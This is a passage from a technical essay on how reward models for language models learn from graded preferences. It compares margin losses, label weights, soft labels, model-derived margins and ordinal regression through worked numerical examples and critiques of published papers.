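Without a margin, M is 1 and x is 3, as before. A margin of 1 makes M 2.72 and x 5.94, so the gap is log 5.94, or 1.78. A margin of 3 makes M 20.1 and x 40.2, so the gap is 3.70. For all the margins in the Llama 2 experiments, the results are:

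| Margin | Gap | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 1/3 | 1.29 | 78% |
| 2/3 | 1.52 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 94% |
| 3 | 3.70 | 98% |

A reward model trained with a margin of 3 predicts that 98% of people prefer A, even though the labels correctly show that 75% do.

Dividing all the gaps by a constant would not fix this, because the margin increases small gaps by a larger factor than large ones. A margin of 3 raises the gap from 0.20 to 1.55 for a pair with 55% agreement, almost eightfold, and from 2.20 to 5.08 for a pair with 90% agreement, a little over twofold. A developer who knew each pair's margin could work backwards to the true share of agreement, but new answers come without the grade that sets the margin.

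The distortion arises because the two probabilities inside the margin loss don't add up to 1. At a gap of 1.10 and a margin of 1, σ(d − m) is 52% and σ(−d − m) is 11%, which leaves 37%. In a model where annotators can also call a tie, that 37% would be the chance of a tie. The margin loss therefore treats the data as if annotators had been free to call a tie and never did. If they had been free to, the absence of ties would be good evidence that the answers are far apart, and the larger gap would be correct. But the Llama 2 annotators had to choose an answer, so the absence of ties isn't evidence that the answers are far apart.

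A margin also has to be expressed in units of reward. In Lambert's example, two answers rated 5 and 2 get a margin of 3. This treats one rating point as equal to one unit of reward, which multiplies the odds of winning by 2.7. Annotators don't have this conversion in mind when they rate answers.

Touvron and colleagues saw signs of stretching in their own model. The margin moved the rewards towards two extremes, and the larger margins made the split more pronounced. They recommended more work on calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale.

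### Weights change how much a label counts

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues move the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −w × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Each label's pull is multiplied by a weight w, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If everyone in the running example gives the same grade, w multiplies the opposing pulls equally and cancels. The gap stays at 1.10 whether the weight is 3 or 300, and the model still predicts 75%.

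Wang and colleagues point out that weighting a pair is like sampling it repeatedly. Tripling the weight of "much better" pairs therefore means counting one annotator who says "much better" as much as three who say "slightly better". But asking three annotators could reveal disagreement that repeating one annotator's label cannot.

Even when a weight does not directly change the gap for a pair, it can bring strength into the reward model. One way is by changing how the model compromises between pairs. Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, for whether an answer cites a source, and is trained on equal numbers of medical and recipe questions. Annotators prefer the sourced answer in 90% of the medical pairs, which they grade "much better", and in 50% of the recipe pairs, which they grade "slightly better" whichever answer they prefer. Without weights, the pairwise loss fits the overall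 share of 70%, which gives a gap of 0.85. With weights of 3 for medical pairs and 1 for recipe pairs, the medical pairs supply three quarters of the total weight, so the fitted share rises to 80% and the gap to 1.39. The fitted share is then closer to the 90% for medical pairs but further from the 50% for recipe pairs.

The other way is through regularisation. When a pair has only one label, the best gap is infinite with any weight, so the final gap depends on what limits its growth. The earlier penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap limited a single label to a gap of 1.6. A weight of 3 raises this to 2.4, and a weight of 10 raises it to 3.4, the same as making the penalty ten times smaller. Stronger grades therefore lead to larger gaps, but how much larger depends on the penalty. A developer who changes the regularisation also unintentionally changes how far apart the gaps for "much better"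 and "slightly better" are.

The weights are easy to change. For a reward model released in 2024, the developer INF had the language model GPT-4o grade about 80,000 existing comparisons on the same three-step scale. INF first used weights of 1, 2 and 3, then changed them to 1, 3 and 10, so that one "much better" label outweighed nine "slightly better" labels. It reported better performance with the new weights.

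### Soft labels set a target

A soft label splits each comparison between the two possible outcomes:

loss = −p × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − (1 − p) × log σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen))

The pull is p − σ(gap). Once σ(gap) passes p, the pull turns negative and training narrows the gap again. Even a single label therefore has a finite best gap, log(p/(1 − p)), which neither a margin nor a weight can provide. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades, which correspond to these targets:

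| Soft label | Target gap |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 |

A finite target can prevent overfitting. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on only the 10% of their data with the strongest preferences, as estimated by other reward models. The training loss fell quickly towards zero while the loss on held-out data rose, which they attributed to the model learning superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss from reaching zero, and performance improved considerably.

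Using soft labels assumes that a grade predicts how many people would agree. If "better" means that 75% of people would pick the same answer, and the dataset has one label that records the majority's choice, a soft label of 0.75 gives the correct reward gap of 1.10.

But if the labels are individual votes, the disagreement is already in the data, and soft labels count it again. In the running example, suppose every annotator rates their preferred response "better" and every vote becomes a soft label of 0.75. The average target for A is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The gap shrinks to 0.51, and the model predicts 62.5% instead of 75%. Even soft labels of 0.95 would lower the prediction to 72.5%. Soft labels are better suited to data like the filtered HelpSteer2 pairs, where the researchers removed the dissenting votes. Soft labels restore some of that disagreement, although the developer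 has to guess how much.

The assumption also fails for small, obvious improvements. An annotator would presumably call the corrected spelling error "slightly better", and a soft label of 0.65 then trains the model to predict that about a third of people prefer the misspelt version, when practically nobody does. But the resulting reward gap of 0.62 better reflects how much the correction matters than the gap of 4.6 that 99% agreement would give. So the label improves scale calibration and harms probability calibration. A developer who cares about predicting choices can check the soft labels by collecting several new opinions on a sample of pairs from each grade. If the original labels reflect a consensus, the developer can then set p for each grade to the share of new opinions that agree with them.

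### Should a strong minority beat a weak majority?

So far, annotators on both sides of the running example have felt equally strongly. Now suppose 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. Perhaps A contains a joke that most people mildly enjoy and the rest find offensive. With weights of 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one, A's supporters have a total weight of 0.6 and B's have 1.2. The reward gap is log(0.6/1.2), or −0.69, so B gets the higher reward although most people prefer A.

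The other two methods can also reverse the order, depending on the numbers:

| Numbers for "slightly" and "much" better | Gap in favour of A | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise loss) | 0.41 | 60% |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Margins of 0 and 3 | −0.48 | 38% |
| Soft labels of 0.65 and 0.95 | −0.36 | 41% |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Weights of 1 and 10 | −1.90 | 13% |

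The winner depends on how hard each side pulls at a tie, where d is zero. Under the margin loss, a label's pull at a tie is 0.5 with no margin and approaches 1 as the margin grows. A strong label can therefore never count for more than two weak ones, and a majority of over two thirds always wins. With weights of 1 and 3, any minority above 25% can win if it feels strongly and the majority doesn't. With weights of 1 and 10, just over 9% is enough. Soft labels of 0.65 and 0.95 pull with 0.15 and 0.45 at a tie, so they give the same 25% threshold as weights of 1 and 3.

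If the reward model is supposed to predict which answer most people will choose, this reversal is a fault, because the model predicts that 33% of people prefer A when 60% do. If it is supposed to guide a chatbot towards answers that do the most good overall, the reversal is the reason for collecting preference strength, since a mild benefit to six people may not outweigh a serious annoyance to four. The second aim is closer to how developers use reward models, because reinforcement learning maximises average reward, but it depends heavily on the quality of the grades.

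The weighted loss gives the higher reward to the answer with the larger total weight, so it ranks the two answers by their average grade, counting grades for B as negative. Like any average of ordinal grades, this depends on the number assigned to each grade. If 60% of the grades say A is "slightly better" and 40% say B is "much better", B wins if "much better" counts for more than 1.5 times "slightly better". If the split is 70% to 30%, the ratio has to exceed 2.33, so B loses if the strong grade counts double and wins if it counts triple.

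Response style can also cause a reversal. If B's supporters happen to call every difference "much better", the weighted loss still counts each of their labels three times.

### Confident mistakes

The methods also differ in how they treat pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al., NVIDIA) compares the losses for several cases in an appendix. The table below uses its figures for pairs that annotators graded "much better". It adds a column for soft labels and, in brackets, the pull of each label, both calculated from the formulas above. A negative gap means that the model prefers the answer the annotators rejected.

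| Model's gap | Pairwise | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.00) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) | 0.36 (0.22) |
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) | 1.26 (0.68) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) | 2.90 (0.90) |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the weighted loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss when the model is confidently wrong, with a gap of −3. They also emphasise that the margin loss is still 2.13 when the model is right but gives a gap of only 1, and they worry that such a high loss could move the model away from correct predictions.

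The second worry seems overstated. Training responds to the pull, which on that pair widens the gap further in the right direction. The margin could do harm only indirectly, by spoiling the ranking of other pairs. The weighted loss pulls almost as hard at the same point, at 0.81 compared with 0.88 for the margin loss.

The losses differ most at the two ends of the table. When the model is already right by 3, the margin loss still has a pull of 0.50, ten times that of the pairwise loss, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that need no further correction. When the model is wrong by 3, the margin adds almost nothing, because the pairwise pull of 0.95 is already close to the maximum of 1. A "slightly better" label with a margin of 1 would have a pull of 0.98, so the margin loss hardly distinguishes a serious mistake from a minor one. The weighted loss is not capped at 1 and pulls three times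 as hard on the serious mistake.

That helps if the model is wrong, but not if the annotator clicked the wrong button. Wang and colleagues expect most annotation errors to be among the slight preferences, which would make the weighted loss more robust. Suppose half the labels are slight and half are strong, and 30% of the slight ones and 5% of the strong ones are wrong. Wrong labels then have 17.5% of the influence if all labels are weighted equally, but about 11% if slight labels have a weight of 1 and strong labels a weight of 3. If both grades had the same error rate, the weights would not reduce the overall influence of wrong labels, and each wrong strong label would have three times the influence of a wrong slight one.

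### Margins from the model's own scores

Strength grades cost money to collect, and most preference datasets have none. Several groups have therefore computed the margin from the scores of the model being trained, or of similar models. This risks circularity, because a model that learns preference strength from its own score gaps may only become more confident in its existing rankings.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) describes a method that computes the average gap over a batch of training pairs at each step. Pairs with a smaller gap than average get that average as their margin, and the rest keep the plain pairwise loss. In a batch of four pairs with gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, the average is 1.5, so the label on the first pair pulls with 0.73 instead of 0.38. Growing confidence normally slows training, but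 here it also raises the margin. If all four gaps double, the pull on the first pair drops to 0.27 under the pairwise loss, but rises to 0.88 with the new average of 3 as its margin.

The margin in this method does not reflect preference strength, since every pair below the average gets the same one. Qin and colleagues hope that margins will reduce the effect of noisy labels, but the pairs furthest below the average are those where the model scores the rejected response higher, including the mislabelled ones. If a batch consisted of many copies of the running example, only the 25% of labels that favour B would get a margin. If we treat the average as fixed at each step, the gap would settle at 0.99, slightly below the correct 1.10.

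In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues instead trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and used the average of the ten gaps as the margin for each pair. Their printed formula subtracts the margin after taking the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, so they presumably meant to subtract it inside the logarithm, as Touvron and colleagues did. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher. A negative margin makes the loss more lenient, so the labels on these pairs have less influence on training.

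This distrust was often justified. Among the 500 validation pairs with the highest average gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest. This is evidence about which answer is better, but it doesn't show that a pair with a gap of 8 differs twice as much in quality as a pair with a gap of 4. The ten models also learned from the same labels, so an error they all share, such as a bias toward long answers, would remain after averaging and increase the margin. Copying the gaps of a separately trained teacher raises related problems.

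Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, reverse the logic of Llama 2. They give the largest margins to pairs that the model finds hard, meaning that the texts are similar and the current gap is small. For a single pair, the core of their formula is

γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(gap))

where γ sets the balance between the two parts. With γ at 0.5, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 scores 0.68, and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3 scores 0.17. This might help a model tell similar answers apart, but it isn't a measure of strength. Two answers that differ by one spelling error are about as similar as answers can be, so the method would demand a wide gap where the difference in quality is trivial.

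The full method also compares each chosen answer with the rejected answers to other prompts in the batch, using optimal transport to decide how much each comparison counts. Comparing answers across prompts creates another problem, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards can now change the margins.

The margin can also come from the reward model's ability to generate text. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their margin is the log-probability the model gives to the chosen answer minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one. They reason that a model that would itself write something like the chosen answer understands the role and can be trusted to judge it. To preserve this ability, they add a second loss that keeps training the model to generate text. The margin no longer comes directly from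 the rewards, which weakens the feedback between them, but both depend on the same network.

As written, the formula adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer, so length strongly affects the margin. If the chosen answer has 50 tokens, the rejected one has 80, and the average log-probability per token is −1.5 in both, the margin is 45. That is very large on the reward scale, and it comes entirely from the difference in length. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

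Preferences over preferences, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, breaks part of the circle by using annotators' judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. The model's gap on the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap on stronger pair − gap on weaker pair)

The label specifies which pair should have the larger gap, and the model determines the size of the gap. The model could therefore lower the loss by shrinking the weaker pair's gap, even below zero, which would mean scoring the worse answer higher. Chittepu and colleagues prevent this by treating the weaker pair's gap as a constant, so that each example trains the model only on the stronger pair.

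The method can still create a feedback loop, because a pair's growing gap may serve as the margin for a more strongly preferred pair, whose gap then grows too. When Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to DPO, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode during training. They steadied it by capping the margin at a fixed maximum and computing it from a slowly updated copy of the model. The final sizes of the gaps therefore depend partly on the developer's choice of cap, although the annotators decide their order.

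### What "margin" refers to

Papers use the word "margin" for several different quantities, which makes their results easy to misread. For Touvron and colleagues, it is a number subtracted from the reward gap. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA describe their weight as a "margin term" moved outside the logistic function. Chittepu and colleagues also include "margin" in their name for a version of DPO with a weighted loss. Qin and colleagues often use "reward margin" for the model's own reward gap, with nothing subtracted. The term "preference strength" is also ambiguous, since in *Secrets of RLHF* it means the gap between two rewards, not a person's judgement.

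Confusing a weight with a margin can drastically change a reward model's predictions. INF calls its values of 1, 3 and 10 "magnitudes" and uses them as weights. In the running example, a weight of 10 on every label leaves the gap at 1.10 and the prediction at 75%. If a developer mistook the 10 for a margin and put it inside the logistic function, the gap would be 10.7 and the model would predict that about one person in 44,000 prefers B.

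## How does ordinal regression learn the distance between grades?

With margins, weights and soft labels, the developer has to decide how far "much better" is from "slightly better". Ordinal regression estimates that distance from the grades. It assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap between two answers with some random error, then picks the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. Thresholds separate these ranges, and training estimates the thresholds together with the rewards.

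### From a gap to seven grades

Suppose annotators choose among seven grades, from "B much better" through a tie to "A much better". Six thresholds separate the grades. In the most common version, the ordered logit model, the random error follows a logistic curve, so the chance of a grade no higher than k is

P(grade ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − d)

where d is again the reward gap and ζₖ is the threshold at the top of grade k. The chance of getting exactly grade k is this value minus the value for the grade below. With a gap of 1 and thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, the probabilities are:

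| Grade | Perceived gap | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | below −2.5 | 0.0293 | 2.9% |
| B better | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.0759 − 0.0293 | 4.7% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.1824 − 0.0759 | 10.7% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.3775 − 0.1824 | 19.5% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.6225 − 0.3775 | 24.5% |
| A better | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.8176 − 0.6225 | 19.5% |
| A much better | above 2.5 | 1 − 0.8176 | 18.2% |

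The same formula can be used in reverse to find the distance between grades. It implies that the log-odds of a grade no higher than k equal ζₖ − d. If many people grade this pair, 62.25% will choose "A slightly better" or lower, which is a log-odds of 0.5, and 81.76% will choose "A better" or lower, which is a log-odds of 1.5. The difference, 1, is the width of the grade "A better". The reward gap d cancels in the subtraction, so pairs with other gaps should give the same width. If medical pairs gave a width of 1 and recipe pairs a width of 3, the model would be wrong.

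With only one label per pair, the reward model has to learn the width of each grade by generalising across similar pairs. As with plain comparisons, these widths are measured relative to annotator noise, so they don't represent fixed amounts of quality.

A single label for a middle grade now has a finite best gap. With the thresholds above, "A slightly better" is most probable at a gap of 1 and "A better" at a gap of 2, halfway between the thresholds on either side. "A much better" has no upper threshold, so its best gap is still infinite. Its loss, −log σ(d − 2.5), is the margin loss with a margin of 2.5. Ordinal regression can therefore be seen as a margin loss that learns its margins and adds a ceiling to every grade except the highest.

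### Ties and typewriter ribbons

Statisticians have modelled graded comparisons for about as long as they have used the Bradley-Terry model. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes a method that Scheffé published in 1952, the same year as Bradley and Terry's paper. Scheffé gave each grade a number and used least squares to fit a merit for each item, so that the difference between two items' merits matched the average grade for the pair. He had to choose the numbers in advance, as developers still do with margins and weights.

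Rao and Kupper took a step towards learned thresholds in 1967, when they added ties to the Bradley-Terry model. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives their formula for the chance that A wins as

P(A wins) = γA / (γA + θγB)

where γA and γB are the positive weights of the Bradley-Terry model and θ is a number above 1. Rao and Kupper justified it with a judge who estimates the difference between the log weights, with some error, and calls a tie if the estimate is closer to zero than log θ.

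This is the ordered logit model with three grades and one symmetric threshold. With thresholds at −ζ and ζ, A wins with probability σ(d − ζ). If each weight is written as γ = e^r, that probability becomes γA / (γA + e^ζ γB), so θ is e^ζ. With a threshold of ζ = 0.5 and a gap of d = 1, A wins 62.2% of the time, B wins 18.2%, and 19.5% of comparisons are ties.

In this model, the 37% left over in the earlier margin-loss example is the probability of a tie. If nobody calls a tie, the threshold that best fits the data is zero, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. So a learned threshold would have avoided the inflated gaps that a fixed margin produces.

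In 1970 Davidson proposed a different model of ties, in which the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio γA : γB : θ√(γAγB). At a reward gap of d, the odds of A winning rather than B are e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model, however common ties are. The same reward gap can mean different things depending on how the model treats ties. At a gap of 1, A gets 73% of the decided votes under Davidson's model, but 77% under Rao and Kupper's with a threshold of 0.5.

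The extension from ties to several grades followed. Tutz's *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extended the Bradley-Terry model to ordered grades of preference strength, with ties as a special case. Agresti then applied the ordered logit model to an experiment from 1958, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-grade scale. Each secretary judged all ten pairs. For ribbons 3 and 4, the fitted gap is 1.94, and the model matches the secretaries' grades well:

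| | Strongly prefer 4 | Moderately 4 | Mildly 4 | No preference | Mildly 3 | Moderately 3 | Strongly prefer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Model | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 11.6 |

The fitted thresholds are at 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 on each side of zero. The grade for a moderate preference is therefore 1.57 wide, more than three times as wide as the grade for a mild one. Assuming equal steps between the thresholds would have missed this difference.

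However, Agresti also fitted a model that compares each grade only with its neighbours. In this model, the estimated odds of mildly preferring ribbon 3 to ribbon 4, rather than the reverse, are 3.4. The odds are the square of that for a moderate preference (11.5) and the cube for a strong one (38.9). Mild, moderate and strong preferences thus count as 1, 2 and 3. This model fits the ribbon data about as well as the ordered logit does, and estimating the spacing from the data instead of assuming equal steps barely improved the fit. The learned distances between grades therefore depend partly on the choice of model.

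For a single pair, the loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3 favours the answer with the higher average grade, as does Agresti's equal-step model. The weights are still a choice, but they are closer to an established statistical model than their critics suggest.

Afsharrad and colleagues present their method as the first principled mathematical framework for training reward models on graded preferences. They may be right if the emphasis is on reward models. But they are wrong to write that nobody had applied the methods of ordinal regression to preference learning. Their likelihood is Agresti's ordered logit with a language model in place of a short list of merits. They cite general work on ordinal regression from 1980, but not Rao and Kupper, Davidson, Tutz or Agresti. Free software for such models, described on RDocumentation's *ordBTL* page (2014), includes the typewriter data. Afsharrad and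 colleagues add a way to train the thresholds and a large neural network together, and they test whether it works.

### Training the rewards and thresholds together

Afsharrad and colleagues try two losses. The likelihood loss is the negative log of the probability that the ordered logit model gives to the annotator's grade. The all-threshold loss treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question. If the label is "A slightly better" and the thresholds are those in the first table, the gap should be above −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and below 1.5 and 2.5. The loss adds up six logistic penalties, one for each threshold, and does not assign a probability to each grade.

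The two losses respond differently to serious mistakes. Suppose the model gives a gap of −3, so it strongly prefers the wrong answer. The pull of each label on the gap is then:

| Label | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly better | 0.96 | 3.32 |
| A much better | 1.00 | 5.32 |

The likelihood loss treats the two mistakes almost the same, a weakness it shares with the margin loss. The all-threshold loss corrects the worse one 60% more strongly, because the gap is on the wrong side of more thresholds. As printed, though, its formula sets the same requirements for a tie and for "A slightly better", so it can't distinguish those two grades. This may be only a misprint, but if the code has the same error, the experiments understate how well the method works.

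Afsharrad and colleagues leave out a third loss, which uses only the thresholds on either side of the labelled grade, because researchers had found it inferior in 2005. But when the thresholds are fixed, its logistic version has the same gradient with respect to the reward gap as the likelihood loss. The likelihood loss only adds a term that keeps the two thresholds apart, so any advantage it has over the third loss must come from how the thresholds move.

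With both of the chosen losses, as with plain comparisons, the scale of the rewards can grow without limit. Suppose the model places every training pair in the correct grade. For a pair with a reward gap of 1 between thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the correct grade has a probability of 24.5%. Doubling every reward and threshold raises this to 46%, and multiplying them all by ten raises it to 98.7%. The predicted grades stay the same, but the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.77 to 0.01. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when every training pair is graded correctly, no finite solution minimizes the loss.

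Disagreement between annotators can keep the thresholds finite. Agresti's thresholds are finite without a penalty because the secretaries gave different grades to the same pair of ribbons, so no model could predict every grade correctly. Hunter gives a similar condition for plain comparisons, which is that there is no finite best fit if the items can be split into two groups and one group wins every comparison between them. A reward model with billions of parameters and one label per pair has little to keep its scale finite.

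Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, both thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best, and lower values made training unstable. Developers still have to choose λ by hand, and it affects the size of every gap.

They also state that the penalty guarantees a finite solution, but a "much better" label puts no upper limit on the reward gap, so the best gap is still infinite if the model can set that pair's gap freely. The rewards stayed bounded in their experiments, presumably because generalisation across pairs or the limited length of training kept the gaps for that label from growing further.

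The thresholds also have to stay in order, which ordinary training does not ensure. The solution is to learn the distances between them as exponentials, which are always positive:

ζ₁ = e^α₁, ζ₂ = ζ₁ + e^α₂, ζ₃ = ζ₂ + e^α₃

Training can then set each α to any number. For example, values of −0.69, 0 and 0 give thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. In the symmetric version, the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones, so three numbers are enough for seven grades.

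Afsharrad and colleagues prove that thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two answers simply reverses the grade, which Agresti had noted in 1992. They also test a version with six independent thresholds, because people may hesitate more to endorse an answer strongly than to criticise one strongly. But "A is much better than B" both endorses A and criticises B. If the answers appear in random order, unequal thresholds can only reflect a preference for the first or second position. That preference may be real, since HelpSteer2 annotators chose the second answer slightly more often, but Agresti handles it with one extra parameter that shifts all the thresholds together. The symmetric version also usually did better on benchmarks.

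During joint training with λ at 0.1, the thresholds stayed steady for long periods and then jumped to new values. The rewards were unreliable during the jumps, so Afsharrad and colleagues excluded versions of the model saved then. The inner thresholds settled before the outer ones.

### Can the model predict grades for new pairs?

If the thresholds capture how annotators use the scale, the model should be able to predict the grade of a pair it hasn't seen. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. They compared the symmetric likelihood method with three reward models trained on weights, margins and soft labels. After training these three, they froze the rewards and fitted thresholds to the reward gaps.

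| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Margins, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

An exact match in 29.7% of cases may be reasonable, because grades are noisy. In the worked example with a gap of 1, even someone who knew the true gap and thresholds would guess the exact grade only 24.5% of the time and come within one grade 63.5% of the time.

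The other three methods perform suspiciously badly, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. The training and test sets contain 9,125 pairs, which matches the size of the filtered HelpSteer2 data before the NVIDIA researchers removed the 22% of pairs with an average grade of 0. If the test pairs are typical, always guessing 0 would be exactly right about 22% of the time, more often than any of the three methods. Its average error could not exceed 2.34 grades, even if all the remaining pairs had the most extreme grade. The weighted model's average error is larger than that, so using its fitted thresholds is worse than ignoring the answers and always guessing 0.

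The likely reason is that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted these thresholds to the training pairs, which the reward models had already seen five times. Margins and weights keep widening the gaps on those pairs, so thresholds fitted to them may be wrong for new pairs. Consistent with this, the share of predictions within one grade fell from 77.8% on training pairs to 48.7% on test pairs with margins, and from 69.3% to 37.1% with weights. With soft labels, which give each gap a finite target, it fell only from 51.6% to 47.8%.

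Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting thresholds after the reward model is trained cannot recover what joint training learns. Their result shows only that joint training works better than one poor way of fitting thresholds afterwards. A fairer test would fit the thresholds to a few hundred pairs that the reward model had not trained on.

The paper also reports higher accuracy on validation pairs from HelpSteer3, a later dataset, where about 55% of predicted grades are exact and 85% are within one grade. These figures can't be compared with those for the other methods on HelpSteer2, because grades may be easier to predict in one dataset than in the other, for example if annotators use one grade more often.

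A further complication is that the HelpSteer2 grades are rounded averages. Annotators could not call a tie, so a 0 means that some slightly preferred one answer and some the other. The learned thresholds are therefore fitted to filtered and averaged grades, and only indirectly reflect how a person decides that one answer is "better" and not just "slightly better".

### Grading one answer at a time

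Some reward models are trained on ordered grades of single answers, which avoids the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's rewards. If annotators grade a poem and an answer to a tax question on the same scale, the two rewards can be compared to the extent that the grades mean the same thing.

The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* grades each answer from 1 to 9. It takes a language model's next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to add up to 1. The reward is the average grade under these probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6, while the rejected answer is equally likely to get a 6 or a 5. The rewards are 6.6 and 5.5, and the chosen answer gets the higher grade with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Training on a comparison raises this probability.

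This part of the method learns nothing from graded preferences. The probability that the chosen answer gets the higher grade is 100% if it is certain to get a 6 and the rejected answer a 5, but also if they are certain to get a 9 and a 1. The loss is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one.

The researchers add that information with a label for each answer: good (grades 7 to 9), normal (4 to 6) or bad (1 to 3). At first they rewarded the model only for putting both answers in the correct bands, so once a good answer and a bad one were there, training did not push their scores any further apart. They widened the target region so that it would. The labels tie the scores to a fixed scale, but the developers choose the boundaries between the bands, whereas ordinal regression would learn them.

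*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on graded answers instead of comparisons. The grades come from conversations between people and chatbots, in which a language model classifies each user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. Discarding neutral messages leaves about 186,000 answers, graded 1 (explicit rejection), 2 (correction of an error), 3 (positive engagement) or 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model estimates the chance that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions, much like the all-threshold loss.

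The reward is the expected grade, which is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities. If they are 95%, 70% and 10%, the reward is 2.75. Peng and colleagues chose ordinal regression for training partly because it does not assume equal distances between grades. But their reward calculation does assume this, because an expected grade counts the step from rejection to correction as equal to the step from engagement to satisfaction.

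User feedback also measures something slightly different from quality. Some users complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues had to correct 572 labels based on such complaints. Only about 1% of the messages they sampled were clear praise, so they also treat relevant follow-up questions as a positive sign, though a user might ask one because the answer was unclear rather than interesting.

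### One set of thresholds for everyone

Afsharrad and colleagues use the same thresholds for every annotator, so response styles remain a problem. If a cautious annotator says "much better" only above a perceived gap of 4 and an emphatic one says it above 1.5, the model can fit their different grades only by assigning different gaps to pairs that are equally far apart.

Statisticians have developed several models that let the thresholds between grades differ from person to person. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews work by Böckenholt and Dillon, who studied taste tests and preferences between cigarette brands and noticed that people may use only some of the available grades. Their model sorts consumers into groups, each with its own thresholds and its own opinion of the products. In a later model by Böckenholt, people share the same opinion of the products, but each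 person's thresholds depend partly on known characteristics and partly on chance.

A reward model could use a simpler version, in which each annotator has one number that stretches or shrinks the shared thresholds. This would need annotator identities and enough labels from each person to estimate the number, so it wouldn't work with datasets that publish only an average grade for each pair.

Labels from the same person may also be related in other ways. Agresti had 53 students compare three colas and first treated all their judgements as independent. Under that assumption, a difference between the drinks as large as the one he found would arise by chance about 2% of the time. When he accounted for each student having judged all three pairs, this rose to about 18%. A thousand grades can therefore contain much less information if they come from ten annotators rather than a thousand.

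Thresholds could also differ between prompts, since "much better" may mean one thing for computer code and another for poetry. Cattelan notes that Henery let thresholds depend on the objects being compared. In a reward model, however, if medical prompts can have their own thresholds, large reward gaps with wide thresholds may produce the same grades as small gaps with narrow ones, and only the noise in the grades can distinguish the two cases. Shared thresholds allow a grade of "much better" to mean the same amount of reward on every prompt, so scale calibration depends on the assumption that thresholds are shared, which may well be false.

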